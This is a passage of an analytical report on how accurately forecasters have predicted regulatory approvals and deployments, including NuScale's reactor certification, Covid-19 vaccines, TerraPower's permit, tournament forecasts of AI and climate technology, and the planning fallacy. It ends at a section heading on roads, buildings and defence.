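The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve such a design once, for use at many sites. NRC staff first check that the company's application is complete enough to review. They then spend years examining the design and asking questions, and an independent committee of experts gives its opinion. The staff publish their conclusions in a final safety evaluation report. The NRC then proposes to add the design to its regulations, takes public comments and issues a rule that certifies it. A power company still needs a separate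 licence to build and run the reactor at a particular site, and before it loads fuel the NRC must confirm that the plant matches the approved design.

NuScale tested a one-third-scale model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, which is not a working prototype in the sense used here. The NRC could still judge the design because it is cooled with ordinary water, like the large reactors that American utilities run, and engineers have decades of data on that method.

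NuScale's first customer was Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), a group of small public utilities in the western United States. UAMPS planned to build the first plant at a federal laboratory site in Idaho.

| Forecast made | Event | Promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | First NuScale plant generating | 2015 or 2016 | Not yet |
| 2015 | First plant in Idaho | about 2024 | Project cancelled |
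| 2017, by the NRC | Safety review complete | September 2020 | August 2020 |
| 2018 | First module in Idaho | 2026 | Project cancelled |
| 2020 | First module in Idaho | 2029 | Project cancelled |

The expected date for NuScale's first plant moved back slightly faster than time passed. The 2008 forecast put the plant seven or eight years away, and the 2020 forecast put it nine years away. NuScale didn't submit its design until 31 December 2016. By then, according to its first forecast, the plant should already have been running. Part of that delay was financial, because the company ran short of money in 2011 until the engineering firm Fluor took a majority stake.

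The NRC, by contrast, finished its safety review a month before its target. It took another 29 months to turn the result into a certification rule, which it published in January 2023. That wait probably did little harm, because a power company can apply for a site licence and finish other work while the certification is still in progress.

UAMPS, NuScale's customer, had decided to use six 77-megawatt modules, which were larger than the ones the NRC certified and needed a further approval. In January 2023 the project raised its target price for electricity from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies. The estimated construction cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The project needed buyers for about 80% of its output, but member towns had signed up for only about a quarter. UAMPS and NuScale cancelled it in November 2023, ten months after the certification.

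The NRC approved the larger version in May 2025, sooner than it had planned. NuScale has other prospective customers, including one in Romania, but no NuScale reactor has yet generated electricity.

Anyone who scored only the approval would count this project as a success, because the safety review finished on time. But the plant was cancelled, so there is no final delay to record. The 2018 forecast has already failed, although its deadline, the end of 2026, hasn't passed. The plant should be counted as still awaiting deployment, like a bankrupt company's product.

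### Which delay each forecast left out

Waiting for a rule doesn't fit neatly among the three kinds of delay. It isn't readiness delay, because the product may already work, and it isn't review delay, because nobody can submit a complete application under a rule that doesn't exist. It is institutional friction that comes before the application, and it needs its own column:

| Programme | Readiness | Waiting for a rule | Review | Post-approval |
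|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joby | Most of the delay so far | Some, up to 2024 | Six to 18 months still ahead | Not yet reached |
| Archer and Vertical | Most of the delay so far | Probably some | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |
| Amazon's drones | At least part of the 38 months behind Wing | Still waiting for the general rule | Individual permissions | Reaching large scale |
| NuScale's Idaho plant | Application came years late | None | Little or none | Ended the project |

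The air taxi companies' forecasts left out most of their own testing. The companies listed the FAA's steps correctly, and Joby even allowed time after the type certificate, but they planned two or three years for work that has already taken more than five. The FAA changed the certification route in 2022, but that doesn't account for the whole delay. The agency can't certify an aircraft that its pilots haven't flown, and Joby's own flight testing is not due to finish until the first half of 2027.

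Bezos made the opposite mistake by treating the FAA's rules as the main obstacle and allowing too little time for Amazon's own drone, which still wasn't delivering three years after Wing's was. Congress set a deadline for new rules without allowing for the time the FAA would need to settle a real conflict between drones and small planes. The law did not make the old rules lapse or the new ones take effect when the deadline passed.

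The Idaho forecasters accounted for design, review and construction but assumed that enough towns would buy the power whatever its price. An investor could have checked that assumption long before the NRC finished its review by asking how many megawatts the towns had agreed to buy.

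## Approvals that came sooner than forecast

Most of the predicted dates scored so far were too early. Covid-19 vaccines are the main exception, because nearly everyone who published a careful forecast in 2020 gave a date that was too late. Researchers could start designing a vaccine on 11 January 2020, when the genetic sequence of the virus became available. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to succeed in a large trial, on 2 December. The United States followed with an emergency authorisation on 11 December, and the European Union with a conditional licence on 21 December.

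### What forecasters expected in 2020

In May 2020 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, people chosen for the accuracy of their past forecasts, when the United States would have distributed enough approved Covid-19 vaccine for 25 million people. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that they gave a 9% chance of this happening by the end of March 2021, 34% by the end of September 2021 and 63% by the end of March 2022. Good Judgment's later, similar questions counted emergency authorisation as approval and required two doses a person for a two-dose vaccine. By that standard, the United States needed to distribute 50 million doses. It had distributed 49.9 million by 31 January 2021 (TimesLIVE, 2021), two months before the date by which the superforecasters had given a 9% chance.

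Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June and early July for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*. The experts gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three events, listed in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*. For vaccination of the general public in the United States or Canada, their best guess was September or October 2021 and their soonest date was June 2021. But by 30 April 2021 more than 140 million Americans had received at least one dose, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The first large trial result and the first doses for people at highest risk also came before the experts' soonest dates.

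McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022) surveyed ten scientists and 11 forecasters from the top 1% on Metaculus each month from June to September 2020, and pooled their COVID-19 vaccine forecasts in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), published that October, describes a model from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The model used interviews with 16 experts to simulate the progress of every vaccine in development 30,000 times. It gave a 1.7% chance that a strict regulator would approve a vaccine in 2020 and a 50% chance by the end of April 2021. It counted conditional licences as approvals but not emergency authorisations, so its forecast should be compared with the date of the European approval.

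The table scores each forecast against the event it was meant to predict. Good Judgment published no median date, but linear interpolation between its two figures nearest the median gives January 2022.

| Who and when | Event | Forecast | Actual | Slip (months) | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, May 2020 | US doses for 25 million people | January 2022 | About 1 February 2021 | −11 | 0.4 |
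| 28 vaccine experts, June–July 2020 | Result of a large trial | March 2021 | 9 November 2020 | −4 | 0.5 |
| The same experts | Vaccine for people at highest risk | March or April 2021 | Mid-December 2020 | −4 | 0.6 |
| The same experts | Vaccine for the general public | September or October 2021 | By April 2021 | −5 | 0.7 |
| Pooled panel, July 2020 | US or EU approval | April 2021 | 21 December 2020 | −4 | 0.6 |
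| Pooled panel, August 2020 | Ordinary US licence | July 2021 | 23 August 2021 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pooled panel, September 2020 | US emergency authorisation | January 2021 | 11 December 2020 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Think tank's model, October 2020 | Ordinary or conditional licence | End of April 2021 | 21 December 2020 | −4 | 0.4 |

In September, the pooled panel's forecast came within about a month of the emergency authorisation, but by then the event was less than three months away. Proportionally, that forecast was no better than the experts' guess about the general public. The panel was also very unsure, with an 80% range from October 2020 to November 2021. Forecasting got easy only once the trial results were in. From 19 November, a crowd on Metaculus expected authorisation on 16 December, five days after it happened.

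The panel's only forecast that was too early was for the ordinary American licence, which the FDA granted more than eight months after the emergency authorisation. If only an ordinary licence counts as approval, the vaccine came a month later than forecast in the United States. Emergency authorisation fits this report's definition of approved deployment better, because the law required no other permission and the government offered the vaccine to all adults under it.

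### How the vaccines took eleven months

In *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, compared the first Covid-19 vaccines with four earlier ones. It found that the last large trial took about four months for the Covid-19 vaccines, compared with 26 to 48 months for the earlier ones. Filing and review took less than one month, compared with 12.

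Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine built on earlier work. Scientists already knew from related coronaviruses which protein a vaccine should target, and the American company had tested its method, which delivers genetic instructions called mRNA, against other viruses, including Zika. It made its first batch 42 days after the new virus's genetic sequence was published and injected the first volunteer three weeks later.

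**Overlapping trials.** A vaccine normally goes through a small safety trial (phase 1), a medium-sized trial of doses and immune response (phase 2) and a large trial of whether it prevents disease (phase 3). Companies usually wait for each result before paying for the next phase. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates side by side, merged phases 2 and 3, and reached the merged trial in 13 weeks. Moderna kept phases 1 and 2 separate and took 19 weeks. Companies also cut the idle time between steps, such as waiting for a committee to meet, from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

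A phase 3 vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group. If a trial needs 150 cases among 15,000 people on the placebo, it takes one month when 1% of them catch the virus each month and ten months when 0.1% do. The pandemic made cases common, and AstraZeneca added trial sites in Brazil and South Africa because it expected more infections there.

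AstraZeneca signed manufacturing agreements for its COVID-19 vaccine in April 2020 and started commercial production that summer, while its trials were still running. If the vaccine had failed, the doses would have been worthless. Governments covered much of this risk with grants and advance orders.

Under rolling review, Pfizer sent data to the British regulator as they came in, so the regulator's staff could read most of the file before the trial ended. Pfizer also prepared the final trial data for analysis in 22 hours instead of the usual three to six weeks.

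Emergency authorisation allows people to use a product before the regulator has finished all the checks that an ordinary licence requires. Europe's conditional licence is similar, since the company must complete further studies to keep it.

The emergency routes required large trials but not long follow-up before use. Pfizer's trial had enrolled 30,000 people by its 54th day. But a four-month trial cannot show how long protection lasts, and people later needed boosters. China and Russia went further, authorising vaccines in July and August 2020 on evidence of safety and immune response alone, before any large trial had shown that the vaccines prevented disease. The World Health Organization did not list the two Chinese vaccines for emergency use until about ten months after China authorised them.

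### Why the forecasters were slow

Forecasts of when a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive were less accurate in 2020 when they started from the timelines of ordinary vaccines. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports a May 2020 survey of more than 1,000 virus researchers, most of whom expected a vaccine within 18 months. The paper described this as very optimistic, because a new vaccine usually takes ten years and even the first Ebola vaccine took five. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about seven months after the survey.

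McDonnell and colleagues' interviewers showed experts how long past trials had taken and asked them to adjust those times. Phase 3 had taken between two and four years, and the experts' most likely estimate was nine months, which was still too long. The McAndrew panel may also have started from past timelines and adjusted too little, since its forecasts resembled the timeline of a traditional vaccine.

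The think tank's model then left almost no chance of a fast result. It used the experts' optimistic answer for phase 3, three months, as the shortest time and their pessimistic answer, 18 months, as the longest. It drew each trial's length from a triangular distribution, in which probability rises in a straight line from the shortest time to the most likely one, nine months, and then falls in a straight line to the longest. The chance of a phase 3 lasting four months or less was therefore (4 − 3)² ÷ ((18 − 3) × (9 − 3)) = 1/90, or about 1%. The model assumed mRNA vaccines could go 10% faster, which raised the chance to about 2%. Even in the optimistic scenario, the chance of approval did not pass 50% until January 2021.

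Past vaccine timelines were a misleading guide because much of the usual ten years is spent waiting. Companies wait for results to avoid wasting money, and regulators wait for complete files. These waits can disappear when governments cover the potential losses. A forecaster who had separated the waiting from the work would have seen that the time needed to run trials, accumulate infections and manufacture doses was much shorter than the historical average.

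Luck could explain why the vaccines were approved sooner than forecast. The experts had given the first large trial a 40% chance of failing, and a 9% event sometimes happens. But a first authorisation in 2020 didn't depend on the mRNA vaccines working, because Britain authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a different technology, on 30 December 2020. Still, all three vaccines targeted the same viral protein, so their successes were not independent.

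American officials had spoken of early 2021, which was closer than most independent experts came. McDonnell and colleagues had warned that governments and companies have strong incentives to show progress. Those incentives are a good reason to check an official forecast, but the forecast can still be right.

The forecasters also underestimated how quickly people would be vaccinated after approval. In July 2020, the panel's pooled forecast was for an American or European approval in April 2021 and for 100,000 people to have received an approved vaccine by September. The United States alone had given a dose to 25 million people by the end of January 2021. Factories had started production early, so the delay that follows approval for most medical products was very short in rich countries. The think tank's model estimated that companies would need until September 2023 to make enough doses for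 the whole world.

### A reactor permit five months early

A review can also finish early without an emergency, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety review for NuScale did. In March 2024, TerraPower applied to build a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, that is not cooled with ordinary water. The NRC accepted the application that May and planned to finish in August 2026. It moved the date up to June 2026 in February 2025, then to the end of 2025 that July, according to Nuclear News' *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). The staff finished their safety evaluation on 1 December 2025, and the NRC issued the permit in March 2026. That was five months before the original date but three months after the end-of-2025 target, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

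The NRC says the review took 18 months, counted from when it accepted the application to when it finished the safety evaluation. TerraPower waited 24 months from application to permit. Neither figure includes the years it spent discussing the design with the NRC before applying.

The NRC credits the faster review to the 2024 ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order sets an 18-month limit for reviews like this one. The first change came three months before the order, when staff were already ahead on the draft evaluation, so the order can't explain it. The larger change came after the order, so political pressure probably helped. Extra staff do not seem to be the reason, because the NRC also reports using fewer staff hours per project.

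The early finish may be partly due to a generous schedule. The NRC completed more than 700 licensing actions for existing reactors and finished 90% of them ahead of schedule, so it was probably setting its deadlines too late. It has since cut its estimates by about 40%, which will make future early finishes better evidence of fast reviews.

It is harder to tell what the NRC gave up. It shortened the mandatory hearing, and a construction permit leaves some safety questions for later. When the NRC reviewed another reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, ahead of schedule, its independent advisers raised "important concerns" to settle before operation, including how steadily water circulates through the reactor at start-up, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation*. Deferring such questions is normal in two-step licensing,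 but some of the time saved may be lost at the second step. TerraPower still needs an operating licence and expects to complete its plant in 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*.

### How to check a new case

The vaccines and the reactor permit suggest six conditions that make an early approval more likely:

| Condition | Covid-19 vaccines | Kemmerer permit |
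|---|---|---|
| Much of the work was done before the clock started | Yes, on related viruses and on mRNA | Yes, in years of talks with the NRC |
| Somebody pays for steps to overlap | Yes, mostly governments | Partly: TerraPower began non-nuclear construction in June 2024 |
| The decisive evidence arrives quickly | Yes, because infections were common | Yes, because the permit rests on design analysis and not on a running plant |
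| The regulator gives the file priority | Yes, with rolling review | Yes, under an 18-month limit |
| The law allows permission before every question is settled | Yes, emergency or conditional | Yes, a permit to build but not to operate |
| Several makers could each be first | Yes | No |

Money and political will can let developers overlap steps and get a regulator's attention within months. They can't quickly make up for missing earlier research or produce evidence that depends on rare events. For example, companies needed hundreds of millions of miles of driving to prove that driverless cars are safe, and more officials could not have provided those miles.

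The last condition matters because the first of many products will usually arrive well before a typical one. McDonnell and colleagues gave no single vaccine more than a 35% chance of approval by September 2023, but a 99.6% chance that at least one would succeed. Of the ten vaccines that CEPI studied, the slowest took 706 days from the publication of the sequence to its first strict approval. Its maker, Novavax, had large external funding and began its phase 3 trial only two months after Pfizer, but a forecast based on Pfizer's 326 days would have been more than a year too early.

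## Which forecasters err, in which direction, and why

Executives who promised cultivated meat and driverless cars mostly gave dates that were too early, while the outside experts who forecast Covid-19 vaccines mostly gave dates that were too late. Knowing which way a kind of forecaster usually errs would help people judge a new date. Researchers have scored several kinds of forecaster, but seldom on the same events.

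### Companies, scientists, sceptics and journalists

Founders and executives who make forecasts in public have the worst record, though the evidence on them comes mainly from two young industries, cultivated meat and driverless cars. Companies that answer an agency's questions in private also tend to give dates that are too early, but only by a few months for drug licences.

Scientists do not err in a consistent direction. Vaccine experts' forecasts in 2020 were four or five months too late. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) describes a panel of researchers and doctors who in 2001 predicted breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next 20 years. In 2017 a new group of specialists judged 15 of the 17 predictions to be close to correct or "directionally correct", and two to be wrong. The panel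 also missed three breakthroughs. "Directionally correct" is a generous rating, since a treatment that reached a tenth of the expected patients could earn it. The result suggests that experts can pick promising treatments, but it is weak evidence that they can predict when those treatments will arrive.

This comparison includes dates from only one well-known sceptic, Rodney Brooks, so it can't show how accurate sceptics usually are. On an ordinary reading of his predictions, his date for robotaxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in a city was more than seven years too late, but he was right that the service would spread slowly.

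Journalists rarely give dates of their own, but they choose which technologies to present as important. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" picked by *Technology Review*. Only four had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies the magazine had not picked had passed that mark, three of them with sales above $100 billion. Funk thinks the editors put too much weight on laboratory science as the source of new products. But $10 billion in sales is a hard test for a recent invention, and an editor may choose a technology because the science is interesting. The study therefore shows that the magazine's picks were a poor guide to large markets, not that its editors expected those markets too soon.

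### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

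The table shows the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that surprised participants most. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened. The climate rows give median forecasts.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
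| AI's score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Average of the four AI results | 9.7% | 24.6% | |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
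| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

One miss on an event given a 10% chance proves little, but all four AI results happened, and the chance of that can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. By the superforecasters' estimates, the chance of all four was at most 2.3%, and by the experts', at most 8.6%. If the results had been independent, the chances would have been about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 500. They weren't independent, because one better model can raise every score, so the chances implied by the forecasts lie somewhere in between.

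The errors on climate technology were in the opposite direction and proportionally larger. Companies captured about a thirtieth of the carbon dioxide that superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of what the experts expected.

In every row of the table, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public had scores that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

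The organisers also scored two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of all participants' forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

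A trend rule also needs a series of past values, and none exists for the first approval of a new kind of product. Even where past values exist, the trend may not hold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts of the year's AI results. Many expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow two- or threefold, in line with earlier growth. The median forecast was $16 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

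These 421 forecasters were mostly enthusiasts. The organisers had recruited them mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on three of five AI tests and too low on the other two. They underestimated AI sales, even though they expected AI to change the world very soon. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

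### Why superforecasters were slow on AI

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in another contest too. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still expected too little progress. Superforecasters also expected Covid-19 vaccines to take longer than they did.

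Their training may explain this. Most superforecasters earned the title in geopolitical tournaments, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Over a few months, most wars don't start and most governments don't fall, so a forecaster does well by expecting little change. That habit leads to underestimates when a quantity doubles every year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups have since raised their expectations of AI's impact.

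The kind of event being forecast probably matters too. An AI developer can raise a test score by building a better program, but capturing carbon from the air requires somebody to finance, build and run a plant and somebody else to pay for the result. Participants may have underestimated technical progress and overlooked the obstacles to deployment. But AI revenue also depends on customers, and it grew faster than forecast, so this explanation doesn't fit every case.

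### Government forecasts of rocket launches

The FAA licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States and has published forecasts of their number. *Past and Future* (2017), by Boll, Sloan and Solem, three students at George Washington University, compared the forecasts published from 1995 to 2017 with the actual number of launches. It counted only commercial satellite launches open to competition among the world's launch companies. It was the first published comparison of this kind, according to the trade site New Space Economy, whose summary gives the figures that follow.

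The FAA's launch forecast for the year of publication was too high every year from 1998 to 2015, even though that year should be the easiest to forecast because many rockets are already on the schedule. The average excess was about 40%, so roughly three in ten forecast launches didn't take place that year. The missing launches weren't necessarily years late, since a slip from December to January counts as a miss.

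The FAA forecast each year's launches several times, starting years in advance. For years after 2002, the average of all the forecasts for a given year was too high by 54%, or about ten launches. The forecast made in the year itself was too high by 47%, or about nine launches. Growth-rate forecasts were the least accurate, with errors from 2% in 1998 to 100% in 2001.

Boll and colleagues could correct for the excess because it was fairly regular. The FAA's same-year forecast for 2017 was 40 launches, which they divided by 1.47 to get about 27. The average of all its forecasts for 2017 was 30, which they divided by 1.54 to get about 20. They therefore expected between 20 and 27 launches. They also tried to predict launches from satellite revenue, government spending and other public data, but found no useful relationship.

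Governments show no such consistent bias when they forecast how long their own work will take. The American nuclear regulator finished two reviews early, while the FAA published its drone proposal late.

### Method and distance

Carie Mullins, a consultant at the Tauri Group, made the broadest check of old technology forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012), a report for the US defence department. According to New Space Economy, the analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by universities, companies, governments and others. They found 2,092 specific enough to assess and checked 1,055 against later records.

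Forecasts that continued a numerical trend did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than medium- and long-range ones. Six of the eight methods beat a random guess by a statistically significant margin. But the analysts couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would come true, so method and range leave most of the error unexplained.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts' forecasts named the most events that did happen, while numerical methods were more accurate about when events happened. Forecasts from government documents were about as successful as others, although they needed more interpretation.

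Fye and colleagues also found that forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. Their retrospective drew on many kinds of author, whereas the meat and car companies were predicting their own products, which may explain why the companies' record seems to contradict this finding. If the analysts counted only events that had already happened, they also missed many of the most optimistic forecasts.

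Forecast accuracy also varies by field. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but they could not explain why from their data.

### The types side by side

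| Forecaster | Events forecast | Usual direction | Size of error | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives, in public | First sales and services | Too early | 80 of 90 meat forecasts failed; median slip of 37 months or more for nine driverless promises | Famous promises, many resting on one event |
| Companies, in private | Drug licences | Too early | 4 to 5 months on average | Drugs without a licence are missing |
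| Scientists and doctors | Vaccines, medical breakthroughs | Too late on vaccines, otherwise mixed | 4 to 5 months on vaccines | One emergency; generous marking of breakthroughs |
| Known sceptics | Robotaxis | Too late on one major step | At least 7.5 years | One person |
| Superforecasters | AI tests, vaccines, climate technology | Too late on AI and vaccines, too early on climate | 9.7% average probability for AI results that happened; 11 months on vaccines | Few questions, closely related |
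| Government bodies | Rocket launches | Too many launches | About 40% in the same year | Counts launches, not delays |
| Journalists | Which technologies will matter | Too hopeful about their own picks | 4 picks above $10 billion in sales, against 8 others | No dates |
| Trend rules | The tournament's 38 questions | No constant direction | No worse than superforecasters or experts | Useless without past data |

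The forecasters mostly predicted different events, so the table doesn't rank them. Drug companies were predicting the last step of a familiar process, while car executives were predicting years of new engineering. If they had swapped questions, the drug companies might have had the long delays.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate when they answered the same 38 questions. Within single subjects their accuracy did differ, but the group that did better on AI did worse on climate. A reader who knows that a forecast came from a superforecaster, but not what subject it covers, can therefore infer little about its likely error.

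### The planning fallacy in experiments

The planning fallacy is the best-tested explanation for why people underestimate how long their own work will take. Buehler and colleagues ran five studies with psychology students, and the table shows their main results. The average times in the first four rows include only students who finished before the researchers stopped checking.

| Who predicted what | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Finished by the predicted time |
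|---|---|---|---|
| 37 students, their own honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| 104 students, a school project of their choice | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| The same students, a task outside school | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| 78 students, a school project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| 41 students, a one-hour computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
| 40 others, after linking it to their past work | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% |
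| 123 observers, predicting for the 41 students | 8.5 | 6.8 | about 68% |

The thesis writers also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. Fewer than half had finished even by then.

The students who chose their own projects were 70% to 74% sure of their dates, so they weren't just stating hopes. Some of them knew that the study would check their accuracy, and they were just as optimistic as the rest.

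When students spoke their thoughts aloud, 71% of the thoughts were plans for the project, 3% were about possible problems and 7% about past projects. They could remember being late before, but they blamed temporary, one-off causes more for their own lateness than for a friend's. An executive who blames the last delay on an unusual rule change likewise has no reason to add time to the next forecast.

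For the computer exercise, the researchers asked one group of students to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished, but this barely reduced their optimism. The optimism disappeared only in the group that also had to describe how the same thing could happen again. Even then, the average size of the error stayed at about two days, because some students now predicted dates that were too late.

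The observers saw a student's own prediction, plus the student's plans, past record or both. Their predictions were 1.7 days too late on average, while the students' own were 1.3 days too early. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2% of the students. The students finished sooner than their past record implied, so relying on it misled the observers. Experts who judged Covid-19 vaccines by the history of earlier vaccines made a similar mistake.

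These findings are about students and tasks that took days or weeks, not companies and projects that take decades. *Backward planning* reviews later research that found the same tendency in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Still, the 1.6 ratio of actual to predicted time for student theses can't be used to estimate how late a reactor will be.

### Money, staff and the choice of whom to quote

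An early date can also help a founder attract investors and engineers, and a full launch schedule makes a rocket company look more credible to customers. The FAA's launch forecasts relied heavily on what launch companies told it. The agency may have had its own reasons to forecast more launches, since that supports a request for a larger budget and more staff. The FAA (2010) noted that its launch office must also "encourage, facilitate, and promote" launches. Boll and colleagues suspected both influences but could not prove either, partly because the FAA didn't explain how it turned the companies' answers into a number.

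Buehler and colleagues mention the same motive in large public works, whose supporters may deliberately understate time and cost to win approval.

Selective quoting can make forecasts look too early even if the forecasters as a group are unbiased. Suppose five founders predict waits of three, four, five, six and seven years for a product that will take five. Their average is right, but a reporter looking for news quotes the two earliest, and readers see an average of three and a half. Selective quoting can also make forecasts look too late if editors want a famous doubter.

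### How to tell the causes apart

A researcher could separate the three causes by collecting several dates for the same products in the same month. In an invented example, fifty companies develop nerve implants for asthma, and the median company takes 72 months to reach ordinary patients:

| Forecasts | Median wait (months) | Gap to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Public dates that newspapers quoted | 36 | 8 |
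| Public dates from all fifty companies | 44 | 10 |
| Dates that all fifty gave in confidence | 54 | 18 |
| Actual wait | 72 | |

The 8 months come from selection, since the only difference is whom the newspapers chose. The 10 months come from speaking in public, mostly because of the incentives involved. The last 18 months could come from the planning fallacy or from an event nobody foresaw, such as a new rule that delayed every company. To tell which, the researcher would give informed outsiders the same files. If they also forecast 54 months, the planning fallacy is an unlikely explanation, because the outsiders have no project of their own. If they forecast 70, the companies probably ignored evidence they had.

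Other tests need less data. If incentives matter, companies should give earlier dates just before they raise money, and companies with secure funding should give later ones. If the planning fallacy matters, asking companies to explain how their previous delay could recur should lead them to give later dates, as it did for the students.

Nobody appears to have run the full comparison, so the evidence is partial. Drug companies' forecasts were too early even when given in confidence, so publicity can't be the only cause. But a company may give an agency the same date it has already given its investors, to avoid contradicting itself. A commenter on the forum post *Planning Fallacy* quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimism, which would favour the incentive explanation. But that is a second-hand account of one experiment, and the students who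 knew that researchers would check their accuracy were still optimistic.

None of the three causes easily explains the tournament's errors on hydrogen and carbon capture. Most participants had no plant of their own to finish, the organisers rewarded accuracy, and the scores covered everyone who answered. Participants may have trusted overoptimistic plans announced by companies and governments. The organisers could check this by searching the participants' written arguments for mentions of announced projects and official targets.

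## How to correct a predicted approval date

People who hear a launch date seldom know whether optimism, fund-raising or selective quoting produced it. They can still correct the date by looking up how far similar promises missed and assuming that this one will do no better. Planners call this method reference class forecasting, and it corrects for the usual error without explaining what caused it.

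### From a suggestion to a government rule

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step correction. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds out how much its results varied, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates usually predict, then moves the estimate towards the class average. The less accurate such estimates usually are, the further the forecaster should move this one.

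Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, they could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of foresight on which 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher with no foresight should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky offered these steps as suggestions and noted that nobody had systematically tested them.

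Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the idea into a planning routine. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes it, the planner collects similar past projects, works out how often they overran and by how much, and places the new project among them, without using an intuitive estimate. The planner then adds a percentage, called an uplift, that depends on how much risk of an overrun the project's owner will accept. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

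Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's that shows why the method must include failures. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled how comparable teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Half of all such teams is five-sixths of those that finish, so if finishing times were evenly spread, the team had an even chance of finishing within about nine and a half years.

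### Evidence from roads, buildings and defence

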